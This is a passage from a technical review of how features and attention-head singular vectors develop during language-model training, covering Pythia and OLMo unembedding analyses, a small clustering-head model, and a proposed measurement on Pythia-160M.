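He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. At a quarter of the normal rate, the matrix lagged behind the activations. Using the matrix from step 512 with the activations from step 256 lowered the loss by 0.91. At four times the normal rate, each checkpoint's own matrix worked best. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. They trained only one 31-million-parameter model per setting. The toy model's sweeps didn't vary the head's learning rate separately from that of the features, so the order in the toy model could also depend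 on the ratio between the two rates.

The singular vectors of the unembedding matrix give unusually direct evidence for the third account. In Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, the first right singular vector of the final matrix was almost parallel to the average row. The softmax cancels what all the rows share, so the strongest singular direction mainly reflects an average that has no effect on the output. Ω may not behave the same way, but the result shows why a large singular value alone is not evidence of a feature.

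After subtracting the average row, He and colleagues also tracked the subspace spanned by the ten leading singular vectors. This subspace moved most between steps 128 and 256 in the two smaller Pythia models and between steps 256 and 512 in the largest, slightly before the dictionary features changed most. As in the toy run, some of the early movement could come from closely spaced singular values in the random starting matrix. Both measurements describe the same weights, so they don't show whether singular vectors move before features in the activations do.

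### A head small enough to plot

In a very small transformer, one can see the directions without estimating them. In *Clustering Head*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025) trained a one-head model with two-dimensional activations. In the simplest version, the input is a sequence of 12 zeros and ones, and the task is to determine whether the sum of the first five is odd or even.

The model represents each input symbol and its position as a point on a circle. The attention head has no key matrix and uses one learned query vector q for every sequence. The score of a point z is zᵀq/√2, so the head reads along a single direction, that of q. In our interpretation, this direction plays the role of a singular vector. Odonnat and colleagues plot q and all the points throughout training.

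In the ideal solution, q points towards the first five positions and away from the rest. The head then adds up only the first five symbols, and its outputs form six clusters, one for each possible number of ones among them.

Trained models often fell short of this ideal. Some attention went to irrelevant positions, but the value matrix mapped those positions close together, so they hardly affected the result. A head can therefore work well even if its reading direction is not ideal. Franco and colleagues' toy head has no value matrix to compensate for a poor reading direction, so its alignment may be closer than we should expect in a language model.

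Training had two stages. In one run, the head's outputs had no clear structure at epoch 244 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but formed clusters by epoch 260, after a sharp drop in the loss. The loss had dropped sharply again by about epoch 365, when the later layers learned to classify the clusters. The clusters depend on the query, the points and the value matrix, so their appearance doesn't show which of these changed first. The model also has only one reading direction, so it can't show whether several features become orthogonal and align with different singular vectors.

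### Why the order remains unknown

None of these studies compares feature directions in the activations with the singular vectors of the heads that read them. They show that features form at different times and that their directions keep changing, as we would expect from the loss account. But the directions would also change if the heads adjusted to the features, or if both adjusted to a change elsewhere in the model.

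Pythia-160M would be a good place to measure both. Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders with 24,576 features for every layer of this model, which is also where Franco and colleagues saw attention become sparser. One could take each feature's direction at a checkpoint and compare it with the singular vectors of the heads in the next layer, after allowing for the normalisation between layers. Searching so many features would produce a best match of about 0.16 for a random singular vector in 768 dimensions, by the estimate in the background section. A better approach would be to first find the features whose removal changes a head's attention, and then follow only those. (This proposal is our own.)

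Even this comparison would miss much of the most important period, because after step 512 the public Pythia checkpoints come only every 1,000 steps, starting at step 1,000. If a singular vector turned a few hundred steps before its feature around step 1,000, both could appear to move between the same two checkpoints. Determining which turned first in this period would require a new training run with more frequent checkpoints.
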